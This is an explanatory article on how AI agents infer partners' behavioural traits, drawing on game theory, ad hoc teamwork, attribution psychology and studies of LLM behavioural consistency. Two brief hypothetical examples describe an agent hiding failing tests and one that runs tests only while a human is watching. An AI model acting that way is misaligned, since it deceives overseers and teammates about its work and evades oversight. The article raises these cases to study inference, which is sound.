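# How AI agents infer each other's behavioural traits, and whether explicit trait models improve cooperation

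## Agents that must work together without knowing each other

When several AI agents share a task, the best action for each usually depends on what the others will do. An agent writing code has to decide whether to build on another agent's module or check it first. An agent bargaining over a price has to guess whether the seller will really walk away. Past behaviour offers some clues. If an agent's last three modules crashed, for example, the fourth probably needs checking. People often form impressions of each other this way, and researchers now study whether AI agents can do the same and whether it helps them work together.

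*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. In a language-model agent, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes the decisions. The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary code around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input text, runs any tools the model calls for (such as a web search or a program), feeds the results back in and repeats this until the task ends. The model keeps no memory between calls, so whatever an agent learns about another agent during a task has to be in the input text, either as a raw record of what happened or as a note about it.

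A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in the same environment, so the result depends on all of them. Some tasks, such as a negotiation or a simulated society, need several actors. In other cases, developers split up a job that is too big for one agent. MetaGPT, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, gives agents the roles of a software company, so one writes the requirements, another the design, and others the code and the tests. Such systems often fail even though each agent can do its own part. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual failures: agents drift from the goal, pass errors on to other agents, keep useful information to themselves or take actions that don't fit together.

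One team of designers wrote all the roles in MetaGPT and could adjust them until they fitted together. Often nobody has that control over all the agents. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples: rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and a trading agent that has to deal with older agents that nobody can alter any more. Language-model agents may also be unfamiliar to each other because they run on different models with different habits, and neither can see the other's instructions. Here, "partner" means the other agent, whether it is a teammate, a counterpart in a negotiation or a rival.

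### Coordination and cooperation

Two agents that want the same thing can still fail because their actions clash. Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, while cooperation means acting for joint benefit when a selfish alternative exists. Two small games from game theory separate coordination from cooperation, and experimenters use both games heavily.

The Stag Hunt comes from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose, without consulting each other, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). The table gives one player's payoffs in each game, using the numbers from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). The partner faces the same payoffs.

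| Player's choice | Partner hunts stag / cooperates | Partner hunts hare / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt: hunt hare | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 4 | 2 |

A player's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the partner will do. In the Stag Hunt, if the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p*, while hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is therefore the best reply only if *p* is above 3/4. A player who has no idea what the partner will do, and treats the two choices as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and should hunt hare. Neither player gains by letting the other down, but both may still sensibly hunt hare because neither is confident enough that the other will hunt stag.

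In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best choice does not depend on what it believes about its partner. Defecting gives it 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. Both players therefore defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. (Philosophers still argue over the special case of a player who faces an exact replica of itself.) In a single round, then, a perfect reading of the partner's character would not help a player who cares only about its own payoff.

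This changes if the game repeats, as it does in most experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the game began this way in 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Skyrms worked through a version in which each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, for an average of 2.5 rounds. He compared Always Defect with Trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects in every later round.

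- Two Trigger players cooperate throughout and expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each.
- Two Always Defect players expect 2 × 2.5 = 5 each.
- When they meet each other, Always Defect gets 4 in the opening round and Trigger gets 1. Both then get 2 a round for the 1.5 further rounds they can expect, which brings the totals to 7 and 4.

So Trigger is the best reply to Trigger (7.5 against 7), and Always Defect is the best reply to Always Defect (5 against 4), which makes the game a Stag Hunt. With these numbers, Trigger is the better choice when the chance that the partner also plays Trigger exceeds two thirds. As Skyrms points out, repetition here turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust rather than solving it. Repetition also makes knowledge of the partner valuable and provides a history of moves to learn from.

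In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The models did well in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family, which reward self-interest, but worse in games that require coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to end up in the same place but each prefers a different one, so the obvious solution is to take turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that took turns. Van Duijn and colleagues add that it could state the turn-taking solution when asked but did not play it. The result shows that skill in one kind of game need not carry over to the other, but these models are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence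 of how well current agents coordinate.

### Working with an unfamiliar partner

Stone and colleagues named the general problem ad hoc teamwork and posed the challenge of building an agent that can collaborate "efficiently and robustly" with teammates it has never met. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check that the victim is breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. They all want the same outcome, and the only difficulty is finding out soon enough who can do what.

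Their proposed test removes a random member from a team that is competent at some task, puts the agent under test in the empty place and records the team's score. It repeats this over many tasks and teams, then compares the total with that of a rival agent put in the same places. This suits the problem because it measures how well a single agent fits in with teammates its designer doesn't control. If a teammate follows a fixed strategy, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best reply to it. This is harder if the teammate is also adapting, because each is then trying to learn a strategy that keeps changing.

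In pick-up football, another of their examples, a good player who joins a group of strangers can fit in by judging her teammates' abilities and choosing a role to suit. She takes the centre of the field if the others are weaker and a supporting role if they are stronger. If there is no goalkeeper, she goes in goal.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the field by three assumptions. The agent has had no chance to agree on roles or train with its teammates, it cannot change how they work, and everyone shares a common objective, though some may also have private aims. The survey lists modelling teammates as one of the agent's four tasks, along with representing what it knows, choosing actions and adapting to new information. Because the objective is shared, ad hoc teamwork covers coordination with strangers but not with partners that stand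 to gain from betrayal, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Zero-shot coordination is a stricter version, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Separate designers train their agents independently, without agreeing on a strategy, and the agents must work together at their first meeting with no time to adjust. Hu and colleagues give cars from different manufacturers as a practical example. In their toy example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both score a point if they pick the same one. If the levers are identical, the players can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Suppose the reward for one lever is then reduced to 0.9. Although it has the lowest reward, it is the only lever that both players can single out. Two players who both follow this reasoning score 0.9 every time, while two who try for the full point have to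 guess among the other nine levers and score 0.11 on average.

Self-play, the usual way to train game-playing agents, leads to this problem because each agent practises with copies of itself. In the lever game, self-play agents settled on one of the full-value levers and scored 1.0 in training. They failed completely when Hu and colleagues paired them with agents from a separate training run, which had settled on a different lever. To prevent agents from learning such arbitrary choices, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training.

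Other-play makes an agent robust to partners it knows nothing about. The agent does not learn anything about those partners, and in pure zero-shot coordination it couldn't, because it must act before it can observe their behaviour. Inferring a partner's traits requires some history, even if only a few rounds.

### Overcooked

Several experiments on partner modelling use a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. Between them, they must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible within a time limit, typically 400 steps. At each step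 a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

Two cooks cannot stand on the same square, according to the player instructions in *CooT* (2025), a later study that uses the game. This rule causes much of the difficulty. In the Cramped Room layout, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, each cook can reach only some of what a soup needs, so they have to pass things across. In Asymmetric Advantages, both can do everything, but one is better placed to load onions and the other to deliver.

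Carroll and colleagues give an example from that last kind of kitchen. One soup is ready and a second pot still needs onions. The efficient split is for the human to fetch an onion while the AI agent serves the soup, but the human is already heading for a dish. An agent that expects the human to play perfectly will assume the human is about to turn round, so it will go for a dish too, and the second pot will stay short of onions.

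Self-play agents in this kitchen scored very well with their own copies but drastically worse with a program that Carroll and colleagues had trained to imitate recorded human games. An agent that had practised with a similar imitation did much better. The pattern also held with real people, though less strongly. Modelling the partner did not always help, however. One of the team's planning agents relied on an inaccurate model of the human, and it sometimes got stuck and did far worse than with a correct one.

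Later versions of the game are still hard. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents invented private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter to tell each other which recipe to make. An unfamiliar partner did not know the signal, so the agents stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. None of the training methods in that study solved the problem.

### Theory of mind and chain-of-thought prompting

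Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to reason about what someone else believes, wants or intends. In the classic test, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a boy called Maxi sees chocolate go into the blue cupboard and leaves to play, and his mother then moves it to the green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look. To answer "blue", they have to separate Maxi's belief from what they know to be true. In the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Language models were passing tests of this kind by 2023. Critics replied that the tests and their answers are widely available online, and that performance dropped sharply after small changes that altered the logic, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors.

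Theory of mind in this sense mostly concerns temporary states. Maxi's mistake lasts until he opens the cupboard. If he were forgetful, that would last beyond the afternoon and help predict what he does in quite different situations. Abdurahman and colleagues likewise distinguish a partner's current beliefs and intentions from its traits, which are more stable dispositions such as being cooperative or good at the job. An agent might need both kinds of information, and it can be right about one while being wrong about the other.

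Experiments that test whether trait information helps need a baseline, usually chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. In the repeated games that Abdurahman and colleagues ran, the baseline agent received the rules and the full history of moves and results, and had to reason about them before each choice. In their tests with the hidden-role game Werewolf, the baseline agents were also told to look for contradictions in what other players had done and to list suspects.

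An agent asked to describe its partner should be compared with a chain-of-thought agent, because writing the description also makes it think for longer. If it were compared with an agent that answered at once, any improvement could come from either the description or the extra thinking. The comparison is demanding because a chain-of-thought agent can notice that its partner keeps defecting, and act on it, without ever describing the partner as selfish. However, longer reasoning alone may not be enough. On tests of theory of mind, van Duijn and colleagues report, reasoning models have tended to become less accurate as their reasoning grew longer, while a method that made a model list hypotheses about a character's mental state and weigh them against the character's actions did better than leading reasoning models of the time. Those tests mostly asked questions about stories, where the model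 had no partner and nothing to gain or lose. They do not settle whether an agent in the middle of a task, with the whole history already available, benefits from forming a view of its partner and writing it down.

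## What counts as a trait

A trait is a disposition that stays fairly stable across an agent's interactions and helps predict what it will do. For example, an agent that hands over untested code on project after project has a trait, and a teammate that knows about it can run the tests itself. A single crashed module is not a trait, because a view of a partner is worth recording only if it will still hold later.

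A teammate might want to know many other things about an agent, and some are easy to mistake for traits. The examples in the table all concern one coding agent that is building the checkout page of an online shop with several other agents.

| What a teammate might know | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | It tends to hand over code without running the tests | Holds from one project to the next |
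| Current belief | It thinks the database stores prices in dollars, when it stores them in cents | Changes once somebody corrects it |
| Current intention | It is about to rewrite the discount function | Ends when the rewrite is done |
| Goal | It wants the page to accept cards by the end of the task | Usually comes and goes with the task |
| Role | It is the team's tester today | Somebody assigned it and can reassign it |
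| Skill in use | It is stepping through the code with a debugger | Describes the present activity, not how reliably the agent does it |
| Complete strategy | It merges a change that passes the tests, returns one that fails, and rewrites the code itself after two failures in a row | Settles what to do after any history of reviews |
| Type | A teammate thinks it 60% likely to be a "careless coder" and 40% a "careful coder", with each label standing for a full set of behaviour | A hypothesis in the teammate's calculation |
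| Order of theory of mind | It adds a comment because it expects the reviewer to misunderstand the code (order 1) | Counts levels of reasoning about others |
| Reputation score | 82% of its past changes passed review | Records results without their causes |

Some of these can become traits if they last. The goal of accepting cards ends with the task, but an agent that puts its own user ahead of the team on every task has a trait. An agent that habitually reasons at order 1 also has a trait, although this habit concerns neither goodwill nor skill.

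A strategy is far more detailed than a trait. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) treats a strategy as a decision rule that maps past interactions to the current action. A trait such as "skips the tests" leaves most of an agent's actions open, but a partner can learn it quickly and use it in tasks where the old strategy doesn't apply. A type is as detailed as a strategy, and Bayesian methods assign probabilities to several types.

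Reputation scores also leave out how and why agents get their results, as Abdurahman and colleagues point out. For example, a teammate should treat two coders with the same score of 82% differently if one has that score because it takes on the hardest jobs and the other because it never checks its work.

### Where the idea comes from

Edward Jones and Keith Davis's 1965 psychological theory of correspondent inference describes when people conclude that an act reflects a lasting disposition. They consider whether the actor had a choice, whether the act was simply part of a social role, and what it achieved that the alternatives would not have. In an example from the science-video publisher JoVE, someone cancels a holiday to volunteer at a shelter, which suggests that they value helping others above enjoyment. Acts that go against a norm, such as openly disagreeing with a group, are more informative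 than acts that everyone expects. By the same reasoning, reporting a bug of its own that nobody would have noticed reveals more about an agent than politeness that its instructions demand, which reveals little.

Warmth and competence come from research on what people want to know about each other. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argued in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that when a social animal meets another, it must work out at once whether the other means good or ill, and then whether the other can act on those intentions. For an AI partner, warmth is how far its intentions favour others or the shared goal, and competence is how reliably it carries them out. For example, a coding agent that makes many mistakes but admits them is warm but not very competent, while one that writes excellent code but hides failing tests is competent but cold.

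*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) had earlier used the same two dimensions to describe stereotypes. It linked pity to groups that people see as warm but incompetent, and envy to groups they see as competent but cold. It also proposed that people judge a group's competence from its status, and its warmth from whether it competes with their own group. The research shows how people sort others, but not that people, let alone AI agents, really differ along these lines. It also gives a reason to base ratings on conduct. Abdurahman and colleagues, who divided the two dimensions into eight narrower traits, defined ability purely by whether an agent's intended actions succeed, because people tend to judge an uncooperative partner as incompetent too.

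### Character and situation

People overestimate how much character explains behaviour. In an experiment by Jones and Harris (1967), participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought. Even when participants knew that the writers hadn't chosen their side, they tended to assume that a pro-Castro essay came from a Castro supporter. Lee Ross named this the fundamental attribution error in 1977, according to Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error*, and later psychologists preferred "correspondence bias". Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, accepted that the early experiments were open to criticism but concluded that the tendency was real.

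Personality psychologists had a related dispute over whether behaviour is consistent enough for traits to matter. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) recounts how Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that behaviour varies systematically with the situation. They held that people have stable if–then patterns, such as being friendly with colleagues and short-tempered with strangers. William Fleeson answered in 2001 that each person has a characteristic range of behaviour, and the situation affects where in that range they fall at a given moment. He measured the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Differences between people typically made up only 20 to 40% of the variation in how strongly people expressed these traits, and the rest came from the same person behaving differently at different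 moments.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) puts this into an equation:

*Y* = *τ* + *s*(*X*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is the behaviour, *τ* is the person's stable level, *s*(*X*) is the response to situation *X*, and *ε* is noise. The paper then adds a term for responses specific to one person in one context, which allows for if–then patterns. The attribution error amounts to treating all of *Y* as *τ*.

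A trait can be worth estimating even if it explains less than half of the variation in behaviour. Suppose that differences between people account for 30% of it. Two single acts by the same person then correlate at 0.3, but the standard formula gives a correlation of 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81, between the average of ten acts and the average of another ten. The trait is therefore a good guide to a person's average behaviour over ten acts, despite being a poor guide to any single act, as long as both sets of ten come from a similar mix of situations.

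### Four hard cases

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, a partner that always cooperates sees ten cooperative moves, while one that always defects sees only one. Both records are accurate, but the first partner will rate tit-for-tat as warm and the second will rate it as cold, so a plain warmth score is not stable across partners. An if–then description is stable, because tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection, whoever the partner is. This trait is reciprocity. A defector that records tit-for-tat as selfish makes the attribution error, because tit-for-tat was responding to the defector's own moves.

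People's cooperation also depends heavily on the set-up. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used data in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Most of the open models in the study did not show this drop, and several cooperated more than people did throughout. An observer who estimated how cooperative a model without the drop was in one set-up could apply that estimate to the other more safely than with a person. The study covered only one payoff table, though, and other prompts might change the result.

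Now suppose the coding agent's harness gives it no way to run programs. It delivers buggy code, and a teammate is about to record low competence. Harold Kelley's work on attribution in the 1960s suggests checking whether other agents also fail without the tool and whether this agent fails only on jobs that need it. If both are true, the cause is the missing tool. "Unreliable" and "has no test runner" predict the same bugs today, but they call for different responses (taking the job away or supplying the tool), and only the second description helps the teammate predict how the agent will perform once it has the tool.

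An operator might also replace the language model behind the agent. The agent keeps its name, instructions and record of past work, but it may no longer behave the same way. Its traits belonged to the combination of model, instructions and harness that produced its behaviour, so a profile or reputation score filed under the agent's name can become outdated without any visible sign.

Lastly, the agent might run the tests only when a human is following the conversation. This is a stable if–then pattern, so it counts as a trait. But a teammate that sees only the supervised work will never discover that the agent skips the tests when unsupervised. Averaging a hundred acts instead of ten would not help, because they would all come from the same situation.

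### Whether language-model agents have stable traits

Asking a model about its personality is a poor way to measure it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Some items describe a trait ("I worry about things") and others its opposite ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent that tends to agree with everything accepts both. The covariance between the two kinds of answer equals the variance of this response bias minus the variance of the trait, so it is negative when the trait varies more and positive when the bias does. The correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences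 between models and 9–16% of those between people. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models but still present.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits were stable but did not consistently predict what the models did in later tasks.

Evidence from records of actual work is more positive. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had 18 recent models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, with a simulated user. Another model, which was not told which model had produced each run, classified the runs on 23 habits, such as when the agent asks questions and whether it admits uncertainty. For example, most GPT and Claude models stated the assumptions they had made, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated, a difference that would be useful for a teammate to know.

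Song and colleagues then built one profile of each model from some of the tasks and another from the remaining tasks. When the smaller set held only 10% of the tasks, they matched a profile to the right model 80% of the time, against about 6% for random guessing among 18 models. With half the tasks in each set, the rate was 90%. The habits were also hard to change. When the researchers told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each habit, the average frequency of those behaviours rose from 3.6% to only 23.0%. Training a smaller Gemma model on Claude Opus 5's work hardly moved its habits towards Opus's. When 14 of the models described their own habits in a multiple-choice test, they picked their most common behaviour 51% of the time, against 33% for random answers.

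The same data suggest how well an old profile might fit an agent whose model changes overnight. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, pairs of models within a family averaged 0.93 for GPT-5.6 and 0.91 for both Qwen and Gemma, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. The Claude models averaged only 0.77, mainly because Opus and Haiku differed so much. An old profile may therefore be a reasonable first guess after a swap within a family, but no more than that. Most of these comparisons were between larger and smaller models of the same generation, so they do not measure what happens when a new version replaces an old one.

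Some agents behave less consistently. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) analysed 9,191 attempts by six coding agents to fix software bugs. It described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length and how often it hit errors, and compared attempts by how each feature contributed to a prediction of success. A score of 1 means the same pattern every time. Across different tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored between 0.77 and 0.83, while three agents built on Llama models scored below 0.09. The Llama agents scored between 0.31 and 0.35 when they repeated the same task, so a partner that watched one retry a bug could easily have overestimated how well its habits would carry over to the next bug. The models are old, and the size of the gap between the two groups is doubtful because all the Llama agents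 used the same harness and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared the raw features.

Irrelevant details can sway weak models too. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, unrelated anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant anecdotes made Llama-3.2-3B over 30% less likely on average to choose the moral action. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, showed no significant effect in several of the tests.

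Prompting an agent to have a certain personality does not determine its behaviour either. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents the same personality prompts in four settings and measured agreement in two of them, a refund dispute and a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire.

| Personality prompt | Agreement over refund | Agreement over artworks |
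|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High extraversion | 10% | 80% |
| Low extraversion | 20% | 40% |

The setting mattered more than the prompt, since even the disagreeable agents agreed far more often over the artworks than the agreeable ones did over the refund. But agreeable agents agreed more often in both settings, as would be expected if agents had a stable level of the trait and also responded to the situation. The order reversed for extraversion, but every rate in the study is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. With so few, a single conversation could account for the extraversion gap in the refund dispute.

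### Whether traits affect results

A trait could be stable and still make no difference to the work. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested this by making whole teams disagreeable. They described every agent to itself with seven adjectives, including "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". Teams of three wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs of agents bargained over consumer products. For the coding and research tasks, a language model counted the milestones each team reached.

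The agents did talk differently. The researchers sorted messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements of others' contributions. In GPT-4o's coding teams, acknowledgements fell from 56% to 7%, while disagreements rose from almost none to 45%. Instructions to be low in conscientiousness or openness had no comparable effect.

The table gives results for ordinary agents, disagreeable agents, and agents given a neutral version of the instruction, which described them as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus.

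| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | None in any condition |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |

Disagreeable teams did much worse at research, except for Claude's, and almost never reached a deal in bargaining. They still negotiated. GPT-4o agents moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% normally, but hardly ever accepted an offer. In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues argue that coding differs from research because code has to follow formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it, while a research idea depends on the discussion itself.

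That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that coding is unaffected is weak. Three of the four models reached fewer coding milestones, by 14 to 27% on these figures, and the study's margins of error were wide enough to include large effects. Some of its baselines also differ between tables, such as DeepSeek's for coding, which is 10.7 in one and 12.1 in another. No model's ratings for overall code quality fell significantly either, but Grok-3's and DeepSeek's declined, and GPT-4o's ordinary teams already had the lowest possible score.

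With neutral wording, GPT-4o's research teams recovered most of their loss, while those of Grok-3 and DeepSeek recovered little. This shows that part of the harm came from the hostile adjectives rather than from disagreeableness itself.

In a small follow-up, Keluskar and colleagues put a single disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones when that agent was in the lead position, 4.2 when it was second and 7.6 when it was third. If this holds up, a teammate would need to know a disagreeable partner's position as well as its trait.

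These agents were disagreeable because they were instructed to be. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) instead measured how cooperative 41 open-weight models were by default. Each model played six economic games. Teams of copies of each model then shared a budget to analyse data and write a scientific report. In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, which leaves less for everyone else. Models that drew more from the pool went on to produce less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, and this association held after the researchers controlled for model size and general ability.

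More cooperative models did not always write better reports, though. In a game where the least hard-working player determines everyone's reward, models that put in more effort later wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Some estimates are also hard to believe. Two games differ only in whether players can punish each other, yet taking more from the pool predicted much higher report quality in one and much lower quality in the other. Opposite effects that large from such similar measures usually mean the analysis could not separate the measures' effects. The evidence that models' cooperative habits affect a team's work is therefore stronger than the evidence about which habits help.

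## How traits are inferred from actions

Song and colleagues identified models from records of whole tasks, but an agent partway through a task may have seen its partner make only a few choices. Each choice is weak evidence of a trait, since a generous partner sometimes defects and a careless coder sometimes writes working code. Most methods therefore compare how probable the partner's actions would be under different descriptions of it, and favour the descriptions that fit best. The methods differ mainly in the form of these descriptions, which can be complete strategies, goals, lists of numbers or ordinary sentences.

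### Probabilities over types

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, set out a method called Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination, which dates from 2013. It borrows the idea of a type from John Harsanyi, who used it in 1967 for the private information behind a player's behaviour. Given the history of the game, each type produces a probability for every action the partner might take next. The designer supplies a set of types, and the agent starts with a prior probability for each. It then updates these with Bayes' rule:

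Pr(*θ* | *H*) = *L*(*H* | *θ*) *P*(*θ*) / Σ *L*(*H* | *θ*′) *P*(*θ*′)

*P*(*θ*) is the prior probability of type *θ*. *L*(*H* | *θ*) is the probability that a partner of this type would have taken the actions in history *H*. The agent calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions. The sum runs over all types, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent's partner is either warm or cold, and the agent initially thinks the two types equally likely. A warm partner cooperates with probability 0.85 in every round, and a cold one with probability 0.15. The agent's partner then cooperates twice and defects once.

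| Partner's latest move | Likelihood if warm | Likelihood if cold | Probability of warm | Chance it cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cooperate | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| Cooperate | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Defect | 0.1084 | 0.0191 | 0.85 | 0.745 |

Each cooperative move multiplies the odds of "warm" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each defection divides them by the same amount, so one defection cancels one cooperative move in either order. The last column, the probability that the partner cooperates next, matters most for the agent's own choice. An agent that is 85% sure its partner is warm expects cooperation with probability 0.745. This is just below the 0.75 needed to justify hunting stag in the Stag Hunt, so the agent should still hunt hare.

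These two types ignore what the agent does, but a type can also respond to it. Suppose the agent had cooperated in round one and defected in round two, and its set of types also included tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat partner would certainly have played cooperate, cooperate, defect. With equal priors on the three types, the posterior probability of tit-for-tat is 1 / (1 + 0.1084 + 0.0191), or 0.89, while that of "warm" drops to 0.10. The agent now treats the partner's defection as a response to its own, which avoids the attribution error.

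According to Mirsky and colleagues, some researchers write the types by hand and others generate them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward). One team used programs that students in a large class had submitted for an assignment. The dominant approach in ad hoc teamwork is Bayesian updating over such a set, usually assigning each type equal probability at the start.

Multiplying probabilities works poorly if partners change. If a type never defects, a single defection sets its probability to zero, and it stays at zero even if the partner later switches to that behaviour. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead add up the probabilities of the separate actions, with more weight on recent ones. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the latest round had a weight of 10, the sixth most recent had 3.75 and older rounds had no weight. The resulting estimates are more cautious.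 With these weights, the three moves in the example give "warm" a probability of only 0.61, and even endless cooperation could not raise it above 0.85.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method on 427 visitors to a science exhibition. Each visitor played 20 rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors against an agent using the method, and 20 more against a simpler program that learned how often its opponent made each move. The type-based agent had only a handful of types for each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs earned the same on average, but in over 28% of games the type-based agent and the human both cooperated in at least five of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the simpler program. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the types, which let the agent predict how its own moves would change the human's. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the type-based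 agent won 53.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the simpler program, because it detected changes of strategy sooner.

The agent estimated that people changed type about every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and every two and a half in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Some of these changes may be estimation errors. If most are real, the agent succeeded by tracking short-lived strategies and learned little about what any one person was like in general.

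### Inverse planning

Each type has to cover every situation that might arise, which makes types laborious to write. Inverse planning derives the partner's likely actions from a goal instead, on the assumption that the partner acts roughly rationally. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. Its inputs are a model of the environment, a list of possible goals and the observed actions, and its output is a probability for each goal:

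*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) × *P*(goal | environment)

This method also uses Bayes' rule, but a planning program supplies the likelihood. For each goal, the program calculates the value of each available action and models the partner as picking an action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × value). When *β* is zero, the partner acts at random, and when *β* is very high, it almost always takes the best action.

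Suppose the partner comes to a wall with a gap in it. Going round the wall is one step shorter than going through the gap if the partner is heading for A, and one step longer if it is heading for B. With *β* at 2, the partner takes the shorter route with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the agent sees the partner go round, the probability of A rises to 0.88. With *β* at 0.5, it would rise only to 0.62, because a less consistent partner takes the longer route more often.

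Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of this kind and paused them to ask which of three goals the moving dot was heading for. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round the wall, people rated goal B less likely than when the wall was solid. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

The result also depends on what kinds of goal the model allows. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. If the model allows only a single, fixed goal, her behaviour has to be treated as erratic. If goals can change, the explanation may be that she changed her mind, and if the model includes intermediate goals, it may be that she had just posted a letter. Allowing goals to change gave the best match to people's judgements in the maze experiment. However, this is evidence about how people interpret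 actions, and those interpretations can be wrong.

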